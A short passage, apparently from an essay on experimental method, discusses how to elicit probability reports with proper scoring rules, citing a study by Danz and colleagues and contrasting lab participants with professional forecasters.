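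These results conflict less than they seem to. Payment may encourage effort when the answer takes thought, but when an experimenter has just told someone the probability, it cannot improve their knowledge and can only distract them. For a short experiment, the evidence supports using a proper rule, telling participants truthfully that honest reporting is in their interest, and offering the formula on request. Danz and colleagues gave 60 participants no figures, and only one asked for the formula. This approach would not work with professional forecasters, who see their scores every week and have good reason to study the formula.
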